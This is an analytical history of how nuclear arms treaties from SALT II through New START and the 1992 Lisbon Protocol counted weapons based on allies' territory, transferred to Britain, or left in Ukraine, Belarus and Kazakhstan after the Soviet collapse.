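Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept the limit of 2,400, which was due to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also kept the limit of 1,320 but extended it to heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles. It left out forward-based and third-country forces.

Leaving out the allies meant that weapons could escape the limits by being transferred, a problem with any rule that counts weapons by owner. If the United States gave missiles to West Germany or Britain, they would no longer count against the American limit or anyone else's. Soviet negotiators therefore asked for a non-transfer clause, which would have barred the United States and the Soviet Union from giving other states the weapons limited by the treaty or the technology for them. The United States refused, and the two sides compromised on Article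 XII, a non-circumvention clause. In the text published by FAS, each party promises not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* traces the allies' public concern about the treaty to a NATO meeting in December 1977, where they mainly feared that it would stop the United States from sharing cruise missile technology. Some European governments saw these small, pilotless weapons as an affordable way to keep their own deterrents credible. A member of the Western European Union (WEU) assembly also asked what the treaty would mean for European governments. The *Reply by the WEU Council to question 192 put by a member of the Assembly*, circulated in March 1979, noted that SALT II was a bilateral agreement and cited an American publication saying that Washington had protected its most important options.

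After the signing, the United States gave the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, its own interpretation of Article XII. It said the article only spelled out a duty that every party to a treaty already has, and would not disturb existing cooperation with the allies or prevent the United States from helping them to modernise their forces. The United States would continue to consider requests for weapons and technology case by case, and a treaty limit on a type of weapon would not by itself rule out a transfer.

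On this reading the clause prohibited very little. It might have stopped a sham transfer, such as handing 200 missiles to an ally for the length of the treaty and then taking them back, but not a genuine sale. In July 1980, while promising to observe SALT II, the United States agreed to sell Britain Trident submarine missiles, a type that the treaty limited in the American arsenal. The two superpowers argued about such sales again in the START talks. Soviet officials had good reason to read Article XII more strictly, but its promise not to "circumvent" the treaty did not list forbidden acts. The vagueness let both governments sign, much as vague wording had in the NPT.

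No one ever tested the clause in a formal dispute. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, which never entered into force. Both sides still said they would keep to its limits, but President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in May 1986, according to the official history on the FAS site.

SALT II had also postponed the question of weapons in Europe. A protocol banned deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, but only until the end of 1981. The 1979 NZPA-Reuter news report *Some misgivings in Europe* said a third round of SALT was expected to deal with nuclear weapons based there, but no third round took place under that name.

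### The Soviet demand for 162 missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It could hit all of Western Europe but not the continental United States, so SALT II did not count it. In December 1979 NATO decided both to offer talks and to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles, all in West Germany, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva in November 1981.

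The United States proposed that neither country should have any such missiles. The Soviet Union proposed to limit each *alliance* to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe. By the Soviet count, Britain and France already had 263, so the United States could have kept 37 missiles and aircraft.

In December 1982 the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, made a more specific offer. The Soviet Union would keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, which came to 162:

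- 64 missiles on four British submarines
- 80 missiles on five French submarines
- 18 French missiles in silos in Provence

The first two entries add up to the 144 launchers, on nine submarines, for which Semenov had claimed compensation in 1972. The United States would have had none of its new missiles in Europe.

This argument had some merit. Soviet planners could not ignore 162 missiles aimed only at their country, and Britain had assigned its submarines to NATO. The British and French forces that a treaty would have left out were also about to grow. A French submarine carried 16 warheads in the 1970s but could carry 96 once fitted with the new M4 missile, which France introduced in 1985.

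The objections to counting British and French missiles against the American total were stronger. The American president could not fire a French missile or stop France from firing one, so neither a control rule nor an owner rule would count it against the United States. Britain and France were not parties to the talks and had not agreed to let anyone bargain with their weapons. West Germany had the most to lose. It would have faced a Soviet force of 162 SS-20s, carrying 486 warheads, with no equivalent American missiles in Europe, and the British and French governments had built their own missiles mainly to protect Britain and France.

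The two sides' demands were also arithmetically incompatible. The United States wanted equality with the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union wanted equality with the United States, Britain and France combined. Both demands could be met only if Britain and France had none of the weapons being counted. The same problem arises in any treaty where one party claims the right to match several rivals combined and each rival wants to match it.

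The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* describes a Soviet package, offered after talks resumed in 1985, that again counted every nuclear weapon able to strike the other side's territory as strategic. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, softened the position on Britain and France, asking only that they freeze their forces and that the United States transfer no missiles to them. At the Reykjavik summit that October, he dropped the issue of British and French forces from the INF talks.

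Gorbachev probably had several reasons for dropping the demand to count British and French forces. The Pershing II could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes, and Soviet generals cared more about removing it than about matching the French navy. The Soviet Union could also cover every target in Britain and France with its strategic missiles, so it had never needed the 162 SS-20s for that purpose. The demand had helped to block an agreement for four years, and the Soviet Union received only the agreement in return for dropping it.

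### How a worldwide ban made location irrelevant

At Reykjavik the two leaders discussed removing all these missiles from Europe while each side kept 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones at home. The Soviet Union could then have kept about 33 SS-20s.

Such a deal would have depended on where the missiles were based, but the SS-20 was mobile. A unit in Siberia could travel west by rail in a crisis, and one just east of the Urals could hit much of Western Europe without moving. Japan and China were within range of the missiles in Asia and wanted them gone. A former American arms control official recalls, in a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, that both governments pressed Moscow to accept a worldwide ban but tactfully avoided mentioning their own safety. They argued instead that the missiles could move back towards Europe, and that the US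 Senate would find zero easier to verify than any other number.

A complete ban on missiles is easier to verify than a higher limit. If a country may keep 33 missiles, an inspector who sees one must find out whether the country has more than 33. The country can also keep the factories, spare parts, trained crews and test flights that the permitted missiles need, all of which would help it build more. If the limit is zero, a single missile or test flight proves a breach.

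Gorbachev accepted the worldwide ban in July 1987, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December. It required each country to destroy all *its* ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846.

Since the INF Treaty's ban applied everywhere, the parties no longer had to decide whether a missile in Siberia threatened Europe, or whether a missile in Sicily was there to attack or to reassure. The treaty used an owner rule with a limit of zero. It banned only the two countries' missiles, but it banned them both at home and on allies' territory, whereas nuclear-weapon-free zones ban every country's weapons within a given area.

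### The West German Pershing 1a

The West German air force owned 72 Pershing 1a missiles, an older type with a range of about 740 kilometres. The United States owned their nuclear warheads and kept custody of them. In 1987 Soviet negotiators insisted that the INF treaty eliminate these weapons too. American negotiators replied that the treaty was bilateral and could not cover an ally's missiles.

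West Germany's Pershing 1a missiles, which had American warheads, were a hard case because the two relevant treaties counted different parts of the weapon. The United States interpreted the NPT as covering only the warhead. The INF Treaty applied to missiles and launchers, and even allowed the parties to remove and keep the warheads before destroying the rest. The missiles therefore counted as American weapons under the NPT, so West Germany could lawfully have them, and as German weapons under the INF Treaty, so the ban did not cover them. Both classifications favored NATO. The INF Treaty also listed the Pershing 1a by name, so the United States had to destroy the roughly 170 it owned and kept in storage, while West Germany did not have to destroy its identical missiles.

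Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute on 26 August 1987 by announcing that West Germany would not modernise its Pershing 1a missiles and would dismantle them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs. This secured the removal the Soviet Union wanted, and the United States avoided the precedent of putting allied weapons in a bilateral treaty. The solution depended on Kohl's willingness, since neither superpower could have made the promise for him.

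The Soviet Union soon benefited from the same gap. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, another type that the treaty banned, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them as well. The Soviet government said that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty was signed and that they carried conventional warheads. American officials accused it of bad faith for not mentioning them during the talks. But the legal argument for exempting them was similar to the one the United States had made for the Pershing 1a, that the missiles belonged to an ally and the treaty covered only those of the two parties.

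### Soviet inspectors in the host countries

The INF Treaty gave each side the right to inspect the other's missile sites, including those on allied territory. The United States could open its own bases in Arizona or Utah, but it could not give Soviet officers permission to enter Britain or Italy. The treaty therefore used the term "basing country" for a state that hosted the missiles or their facilities without being a party.

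On 11 December 1987, three days after the INF Treaty was signed, the United States concluded an agreement in Brussels with the five Western basing countries. They agreed to allow inspections of the listed American sites, admit the inspectors and give them legal immunities. Each also exchanged notes with the Soviet Union, so that the permission did not depend only on an American promise. The Soviet Union made similar arrangements for East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where it had based missiles.

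In the summer of 1988, Soviet inspectors began inspecting bases such as Greenham Common in England and Comiso in Sicily. The Netherlands also had to accept inspections, although the missiles planned for its base at Woensdrecht had never arrived. The right to inspect lasted for 13 years, long after the last missile had left, because missiles could have been brought back to an empty base.

The INF Treaty counted the missiles as American and held the United States responsible for any breach. The host countries gave inspectors access but had no limits of their own to observe. This arrangement is probably the most useful part of the treaty for later agreements, because counting weapons against their owner can work on foreign soil if the host lets the other side inspect them. The CFE treaty also had inspectors visit stationed forces. However, the INF arrangement required seven additional governments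 to cooperate, and all seven had a strong interest in the treaty's success.

### The end of the treaty in 2019

The ban outlasted the Soviet Union by almost 28 years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range, and later identified it as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres. It complained in turn about the American missile-defence site in Romania, whose Mark 41 launchers are similar to those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Neither accusation depended on where the weapons were. If the 9M729 had the range that American officials claimed, it was illegal anywhere in Russia, and if the Mark 41 counted as a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles, it would have been illegal in the United States too.

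American officials also complained that the treaty left out China, a rival that had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The Soviet Union had raised a similar objection in the 1980s, when it argued that the count ignored nuclear powers allied with the United States.

The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August. On 18 August it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from an island off California, using a Mark 41 launcher.

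## START: no basing abroad and an exception for Britain

The INF Treaty worked on allied territory because seven host countries agreed to admit foreign inspectors. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons, the United States refused to accept inspections abroad, and the two governments settled on a simpler rule. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which they signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, banned both of them from basing those weapons in other countries. That removed most of the problem of weapons owned by one country and hosted by another, but START still needed exceptions for weapons that travel and for missiles that the United States was selling to Britain.

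According to the Acronym Institute, START came into force on 5 December 1994. By then, four states had replaced the Soviet Union as parties to the treaty, which lasted 15 years.

### The ban on basing abroad

In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of START, titled *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, paragraph 28 of Article V bars each party from basing the weapons limited by the treaty "outside its national territory". Those weapons were intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers.

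The Soviet Union proposed the ban, as US Secretary of State James Baker recalled in one of the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991). The ban would address a Soviet objection to American submarine bases abroad that dated from the SALT talks, and the Soviet Union would give up almost nothing in return. It said it had no strategic weapons abroad, and it had few allies near the United States where it might have wanted to put some. By 1991 the United States had little to give up either. Its missile submarines had left Spain in 1979, and Guam is American territory, so their only remaining foreign base was Holy Loch in Scotland.

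American missile submarines had operated from Holy Loch for almost thirty years, but Baker wrote that the United States did "not regard our operations in Holy Loch, Scotland as basing". Under that definition, the submarines could have stayed after the ban took effect, so the two governments dealt with Holy Loch separately. Baker promised to withdraw the submarines within five months of the treaty's entry into force and not to set up anything similar elsewhere. The Soviet foreign minister, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, accepted and made a matching promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty* describes these promises as political commitments, not legal ones. The US Navy left in 1992, more than two years before START took effect. Its newer Trident missiles could fly over 7,000 kilometres, so it had little need for a base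 that close to the Soviet Union.

The ban on basing abroad depended on who governed a place, not on how close it was to the other side, which suited a treaty whose main purpose was to cap each side's total. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, defines American national territory to include Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands. Guam is roughly 3,500 kilometres from Vladivostok and nearly three times as far from California. The United States had no heavy bombers permanently based there in 1991, but it could move some in if it listed the base and opened it to Soviet inspectors. The Soviet Union could likewise have put bombers in Chukotka, less than 100 kilometres from Alaska.

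START also left out the shorter-range aircraft in Europe and on carriers that the two sides had argued over in SALT. Soviet negotiators again asked to count these forward-based systems, and the Americans again refused. The treaty also excluded the Soviet Backfire bomber. In return, the Soviet Union made a political promise to have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy, and not to give them intercontinental range.

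### Submarine visits and bombers abroad

Submarines visit foreign ports, and the United States often flies its heavy bombers from allied airfields in conventional wars. B-52s had bombed Iraq from bases in England, Spain and the Indian Ocean months before the signing. The parties therefore had to define the difference between visiting and basing.

They did so in the eighth of 38 "agreed statements", which are legally part of the treaty. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*, defines lawful bases as permanent ones on national territory, listed in the treaty and equipped to support the weapons in the long term. It leaves alone the rights that states have under international law to sail submarines, fly aircraft and visit foreign ports. It also lets each party station heavy bombers abroad temporarily "for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty". Two rules on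 notice apply to the bombers:

- If bombers stay abroad for more than 30 days at a time, their owner must tell the other party before the 30th day ends.
- If more than 30 bombers are abroad at once, the owner must tell the other party within 48 hours.

Neither rule limits how many bombers a party can keep abroad or for how long. A party that gave notice could keep 50 bombers abroad for a year, and the other party could only argue that the stay was no longer temporary.

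START had an owner rule as well as a basing ban, so a weapon still counted toward its owner's ceiling while it was abroad. An American bomber in England counted toward the American ceiling, as it would have in North Dakota.

| Case | Allowed under START? | Counted against |
|---|---|---|
| US missile submarine visiting a Scottish port | Yes | United States |
| US missile submarine permanently based in Scotland | No | United States, which would be in breach |
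| 20 US bombers in England for three weeks | Yes, without notice | United States |
| The same 20 bombers for six weeks | Yes, with notice before day 30 ends | United States |
| 40 US bombers in England for one week | Yes, with notice within 48 hours | United States |
| US bombers permanently based on Guam | Yes, with inspections | United States |
| US-made Trident II missile on a British submarine | Yes | Nobody |

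The 30-day rule may have a gap. Suppose the United States keeps 25 bombers in England all year but swaps them for another 25 every four weeks. No bomber stays abroad for more than 30 days, and no more than 30 are abroad at once, except perhaps on the day of an exchange. The statement refers to a party that stations "heavy bombers" abroad for a period, which could be counted for each aircraft or for the presence of any bombers at all. The text allows either reading, but the second is better, for the same reason that a constant rotation of armed bombers at Tindal should count as stationing.

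A party that suspected a hidden base had few ways to check. Baker wrote in his letter that the United States could not accept a provision for inspections outside national territory. The agreed statement instead obliges the parties to discuss ambiguities and provide information, and does not "rule out" that this might include a visit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, this gives neither party a right to inspect. Because the United States refused, Britain and other allies did not need to sign agreements like those that INF inspections had required. The refusal probably did little harm, since a base for strategic weapons needs piers or long runways, secure storage and a large staff, which a satellite can watch for. It is harder to judge by satellite whether a squadron has stayed too long.

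In a crisis, either party could also declare an "operational dispersal", send its bombers, submarines and mobile missiles wherever it thought they would survive, and suspend inspections and routine notifications until the dispersal ended. By that point all heavy bombers had to be back on national territory. If some needed to stay abroad, the parties had to consult immediately.

### Warheads as a unit of account

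In START, "attribution" means assigning a number of warheads to a missile or bomber, regardless of how many it carries, rather than assigning a weapon to a state. The American commentary says a warhead in the treaty is "not a physical object, but a unit of account".

Article II of START, in the copy published by the US State Department, gave each side seven years to cut to no more than 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 2,246 missiles and bombers with 10,563 warheads in September 1990, and the Soviet Union had 2,500 with 10,271. Each had to cut its attributed warheads by a little over 40 per cent.

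START counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads and the American Trident II as eight. Satellite images show silos and submarine tubes but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so fixed numbers let each side work out most of the other's total from the images. Neither side could lower its total by claiming that a launcher was empty, because a deployed launcher counted as holding a missile even if its owner had taken the missile out. Inspectors could look under selected nose cones to check that a missile carried no more warheads than the number set for its type, but the missile still counted as that number if it carried fewer.

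START counted a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with. A country could cheat by testing a large missile with one warhead and adding more later, so the negotiators set a minimum for most new designs. The minimum was based on 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight, the load it can carry towards its target, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it. In the commentary's example, a missile has a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and its lightest tested warhead weighs 100 kilograms. Dividing 440 by 100 gives 4.4, so the missile counts as at least four warheads.

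A country could also lower the number of warheads counted for an existing missile type by removing some, but only under strict conditions and by no more than 1,250 warheads in total. For most types, if it removed more than two warheads from each missile, it had to destroy the platforms that had held them and fit new ones. Otherwise it could have claimed the reduction and then put the warheads back in a crisis.

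START generally counted a bomber as fewer warheads than it could carry. An American bomber equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to 16. These rates applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and any beyond that counted at full capacity. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as gravity bombs, counted as one warhead. The usual argument for undercounting bombers was that they take hours to arrive and can turn back, so they are less suited to a surprise attack.

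New START instead counted the actual warheads on missiles and counted each bomber as one warhead. If the United States had 100 Trident II missiles with four warheads each, and 50 bombers with 20 nuclear cruise missiles each, the treaty would count 450 warheads.

| | 100 missiles | 50 bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads the force could deliver | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Counted under START | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |
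| Counted under New START | 400 | 50 | 450 |

START miscounts both the missile and the bomber weapons in this force, but the errors nearly cancel. New START's count is exactly right for the missiles but misses 950 of the 1,000 weapons on the bombers. Its negotiators had some justification, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so counting what was actually on board would usually have given zero.

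### The Trident missiles sold to Britain

The Soviet Union had wanted a non-transfer clause in SALT II but got only a vague promise not to circumvent the treaty. It got the clause in START, whose First Agreed Statement bars the parties from transferring weapons limited by the treaty to third states. The statement exempts "patterns of cooperation" that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed. Article XVI, which forbids the parties to take on obligations that conflict with the treaty, has the same exemption.

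Only one such pattern involved strategic weapons. The United States had agreed to sell Britain the Trident II, keep supporting it, and store and prepare all of Britain's spare missiles at King's Bay in Georgia. Britain makes its own warheads, so under the American interpretation of the NPT, the sale transferred no nuclear weapons.

A Trident II on a British submarine did not count toward any country's START limits. Storage at King's Bay made little difference to the count, because START set no overall ceiling on submarine missiles in storage. Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy, so the same missile could serve on an American submarine and later on a British one. This did not disrupt the count. START assumed that each American launch tube held a missile and counted it against the United States, so in practice a missile's nationality depended on whose tube it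 was in.

The exemption was worth a fair amount to NATO. Britain was planning four submarines with 16 missile tubes each. At eight warheads per missile, START would have counted these 64 missiles as 512 warheads, about a tenth of the 4,900 that each superpower could have on ballistic missiles. If the Soviet Union had succeeded in having them counted against the American limit, the United States would have had to give up nearly three of its Trident submarines, which carried 24 missiles each.

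American negotiators refused any limit on the British force. In a formal statement on 9 December 1989, they said that START did not apply to it and that Britain could test and deploy the Trident II with any number of warheads. British tests would not raise the number of warheads counted for American missiles of the same type.

That last point left a loophole. START barred the United States from testing a Trident II with more than eight warheads, but the Americans could have launched one with twelve from Florida and called it British. On 11 July 1990 the chief American negotiator gave an assurance that any intercontinental or submarine missile launched from American soil would count as American and be subject to the treaty's warhead limits. The chief Soviet negotiator replied that his government was satisfied.

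For these launches the parties had adopted a host rule, under which a British missile fired from a pad in Florida would have counted as American because of where it took off. But the assurance covered only American soil. A British submarine could still have tested a Trident II with twelve warheads at sea while American radar tracked the flight, and the United States might have learned much of what its own test would have shown. According to the American commentary, the treaty doesn't regulate this help.

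### Whether Britain was a loophole

The Soviet Union had complained about British submarines since 1972 and bargained over this exemption in detail, so "loophole" is misleading if it suggests an oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* reports that Soviet negotiators first tried to limit the exemption to the Trident II, then to submarine missiles in general. The United States rejected both limits, so the exemption could have covered a later missile or a different kind of weapon.

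In return, the Soviet Union got two assurances from the United States, both recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991). The United States declared that Britain was the only country with which it had such an arrangement, so it could not start selling strategic missiles to West Germany or Japan and call that existing cooperation. It also endorsed a statement by the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that Britain's force would remain "a minimum one in no way comparable" to those of the superpowers. The treaty also required notice of each transfer.

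The Soviet Union replied that it would consider its "supreme interests" in jeopardy, and claim the right to withdraw, if the United States changed its cooperation with Britain in a way that circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance. START already let either party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. With this statement, the Soviet Union only explained publicly, in advance, what one such event would be.

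So the concession came with a condition, but a weak one, because "minimum" set no numerical limit. If the United States had sold Britain 400 more missiles, no clause of the treaty would have clearly forbidden it, though the same missiles would have counted as 3,200 warheads under START had they stayed American. Moscow's only real remedy was to withdraw from the treaty, which would have freed the United States from its limits too. A ceiling on sales, say 100 deployed missiles for Britain, would have protected the Soviet Union much better. Washington would probably have refused that too, since it would have meant negotiating limits on the forces of a country that was not part of the talks.

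The exemption also favoured the United States. It protected existing arrangements on both sides, but only the United States had one when the two countries signed. The Soviet Union confirmed in a separate statement that it had no similar arrangement with anyone, and the American commentary concludes that the treaty therefore barred it from starting one.

Britain built only the four submarines it had planned, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia used the exemption as grounds to leave the treaty. The arrangement worked because Britain had neither the money nor the desire for a much larger force. It would have been far riskier with a richer or more ambitious ally, and the wording of the exemption would not have reduced that risk.

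### New START and its expiry

START expired in December 2009. New START, in force from February 2011, kept START's rules on location and transfer almost unchanged. The parties could not base strategic weapons outside their national territory, but submarines could visit foreign ports and bombers could go abroad temporarily with notice. The parties also could not transfer the weapons to others, except under patterns of cooperation that existed when they signed, so the British exemption continued.

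The new method of counting warheads proved more fragile because an exact count for each missile depends on inspectors opening up some of the missiles. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would stay within the limits. After that, each side could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite but had no agreed way to check how many warheads were on the missiles. START's cruder rule, a fixed count per missile, would have worked better without inspectors because it did not depend on the actual load.

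In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without such an agreement. That day President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. No treaty has replaced New START, so these commitments are only statements of policy, and they concern the treaty's numerical limits.

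The basing ban and the non-transfer clause ended with the treaty. Russia could now base strategic bombers or intercontinental missiles in Belarus without breaking any agreement with the United States, and the United States could sell Trident missiles to another ally. The NPT would still forbid either country to hand over the warheads. If Australia agreed, the United States could also base B-52s permanently at Tindal, but Australia would still have to keep nuclear weapons out of the base's bunkers.

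## Soviet nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan after 1991

The Soviet Union, one of START's two parties, broke up in December 1991, less than five months after signing the treaty. Its long-range nuclear weapons were then in four new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. START counted each weapon against its owner and let owners base weapons only on their own territory, but there was no agreement on who now owned the Soviet weapons. Russia commanded the forces and expected to inherit them, while Ukraine claimed to own those on its territory. The governments eventually kept the Soviet limit undivided, made all four successors jointly responsible for it, and left ownership unresolved.

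### What each republic had

*Proliferation and Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) lists the missiles and bombers that each republic inherited. The last column applies START's attribution rules, under which a Soviet bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as eight warheads.

| | Missiles (warheads on each) | Heavy bombers | Warheads under START's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19 (6), 46 SS-24 (10) | 44 | 1,592 |
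| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 (10) | 40 | 1,360 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25 (1) | None | 81 |

The total of 3,033 was a little under 30 per cent of the Soviet Union's 10,271. The actual number of warheads was higher, because START undercounted those on bombers. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), by an American diplomat who took part in the later talks, puts the number of strategic warheads in Ukraine at about 1,900, more than Britain, France and China had combined.

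Ukraine also had between 2,500 and 2,900 tactical weapons, which START did not cover. Russia had removed them all by May 1992, though President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the transfers for some weeks because he had no proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons. On a visit to Washington that May, Kravchuk told reporters about half had left. The next day he said all had left except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Either his defence ministry had not told him the transfers were complete or Russia had not told Ukraine.

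### Who could launch the weapons and who guarded them

On 30 December 1991, the leaders of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of most of the former Soviet republics, agreed to keep the strategic forces under a joint command. The Russian president would decide on nuclear use in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A special telephone line connected the four leaders. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) reports an allegation that President Boris Yeltsin then signed a secret decree allowing him to skip the consultation in an emergency.

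Kravchuk wanted a firmer veto over missiles in Ukraine. In April 1992 he asserted "administrative" control of the strategic forces, which covered everything except the power to order a launch. His experts considered a "blocking button", but the head of the Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told him it would not work without Russian cooperation.

Kravchuk got an oral code instead. *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a debate over Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb*, explains how it worked. Kravchuk shared the code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missiles in Ukraine and was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Only Yeltsin had the briefcase and the authorisation code that could start a launch. Kravchuk could therefore refuse a launch but not start one, and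 his refusal would work only if Mikhtyuk was loyal to him.

By the autumn of 1993, Ukrainians were guarding the stored warheads both inside and outside the bunkers. American officials had assumed that Russian troops guarded the inside until Ukrainian officials told them otherwise that autumn, and Russian officials confirmed it. In her reply to Pifer, Budjeryn cites a memoir by a former missile commander that dates the transfer of the three central depots to Ukrainian forces to 1992, and she accepts that her book was wrong to say Moscow had kept them. Russian officers seem to have been relaxed about the arrangement because they had served with the Ukrainians who now held the keys, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

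Ukraine had much more physical control over the weapons on its territory than a NATO host has. American troops guard the bombs at Büchel, whereas Ukrainians guarded the warheads in Ukraine, ran the missile bases and flew the bombers. Ukraine was still not a nuclear power by President Johnson's 1966 test, because it could not fire the weapons without Russia. Outsiders could easily have got this wrong, because even the United States took nearly two years to learn who was in the bunkers.

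### The choice between two parties and five

In January 1992 American negotiators offered the four Soviet successor states two ways to save START. Russia could become the only party besides the United States and make its own arrangements with the other three republics, or all five states could sign a protocol. Russia preferred the first option, but the other three wanted the second because they thought the first slighted their independence.

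The first option would have treated Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as "basing countries", like the hosts of INF missiles. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, which reproduces the American government's commentary, this had the clear advantage of not making the three republics parties to a treaty on strategic weapons. Making them parties might imply that they owned and controlled such weapons, which would conflict with the NPT. But this option would have needed an exception to START's basing ban, since Russia would have had missiles in three foreign countries.

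Russia could not get the three republics to agree, and by April the United States was pushing for a protocol with five signatures.

### The Lisbon Protocol

The five governments signed the protocol in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. Its six articles, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol*, are short:

- Article I makes the four states successors to the Soviet Union "in connection with the Treaty" and gives them its obligations.
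- Article II tells the four to arrange among themselves how to meet the limits, admit inspectors on equal terms everywhere and divide the costs.
- Article III defines "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as the four states, and its "national territory" as their combined territory. It also settles practical points such as working languages.
- Article IV gives all four a place on the treaty's joint commission, on terms to be worked out.
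- Article V commits Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time".
- Article VI requires each state to ratify START together with the protocol, and brings the treaty into force only when the last one has done so.

Article III dealt with the basing ban by treating the combined territory of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as a single "national territory". A missile in Kazakhstan was therefore on national territory whoever owned it, and a missile moved from Belarus to Russia remained there. The four states could transfer missiles among themselves but not to anyone else.

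The protocol treats the four states as equals, and the three smaller ones would not accept a text that required them to disarm while Russia kept its weapons. Their leaders instead promised, in separate letters to President George H. W. Bush, to eliminate the nuclear weapons "located" in their countries within START's seven-year reduction period. The United States regarded the letters as legally binding. The word "located" left open whether the weapons in Ukraine were Russian or Ukrainian, so Kravchuk could make the promise and Russia could accept it without either side conceding ownership.

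The American commentary also explains how countries with many nuclear weapons on their territory could join the NPT as non-nuclear states. It argues that the presence of weapons does not amount to ownership or control, and that a right to be asked before Russia used them would not give a country control either. These are essentially the arguments used to defend keeping American bombs in Germany, applied to missiles in Ukraine under Russian command.

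### One account for four countries

START's limit of 6,000 warheads now applied to the four states' combined forces. According to FAS's commentary, individual states had no quotas of their own. Inspections were also counted collectively, so the United States could look under missile nose cones ten times a year in total across the four countries. Under the CFE treaty, by contrast, each successor state got a share of the Soviet tanks and aircraft.

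The joint account let the United States count missiles without settling who owned them. A rule based on ownership would have been held up by the Ukrainian dispute, and a host rule would have given Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan their own accounts and perhaps a claim to be nuclear powers.

It left open which weapons had to be eliminated. Together, the four countries had to cut 4,271 of the 10,271 attributed warheads. Eliminating all those outside Russia would remove 3,033, so Russia would have to cut only about 1,240 of its own. If each country instead cut by the same proportion, Ukraine could keep more than 900. In November 1993 the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, approved START on the condition that Ukraine need eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads. START required the Soviet Union as a whole to cut by those percentages, so the Rada was apparently claiming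 a proportional share of the Soviet limit.

A joint limit is also hard to enforce against any one member. If Ukraine had kept its 46 SS-24s, with 460 warheads, while Russia cut its forces to 5,540 warheads, the four states would have met the limit of 6,000 exactly, and the United States could not have used that limit to object to Ukraine's missiles. The letters solved this problem by setting a limit of zero for each of the three host states, and each state owed that obligation directly to the United States.

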